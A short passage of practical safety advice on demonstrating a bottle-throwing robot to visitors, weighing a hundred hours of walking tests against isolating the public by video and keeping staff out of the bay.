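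The existing 30 runs used a different version of the robot, so they do not replace the hundred hours of walking, even though with a tested fence they meet the upper limit for the public. A hundred hours is reasonably practicable for a small team.

If the team has only a week, it can put the visitors in another room and show them the robot by video. The robot can then throw bottles at any speed, provided that the staff stay out of the bay and somebody has planned for a battery fire.
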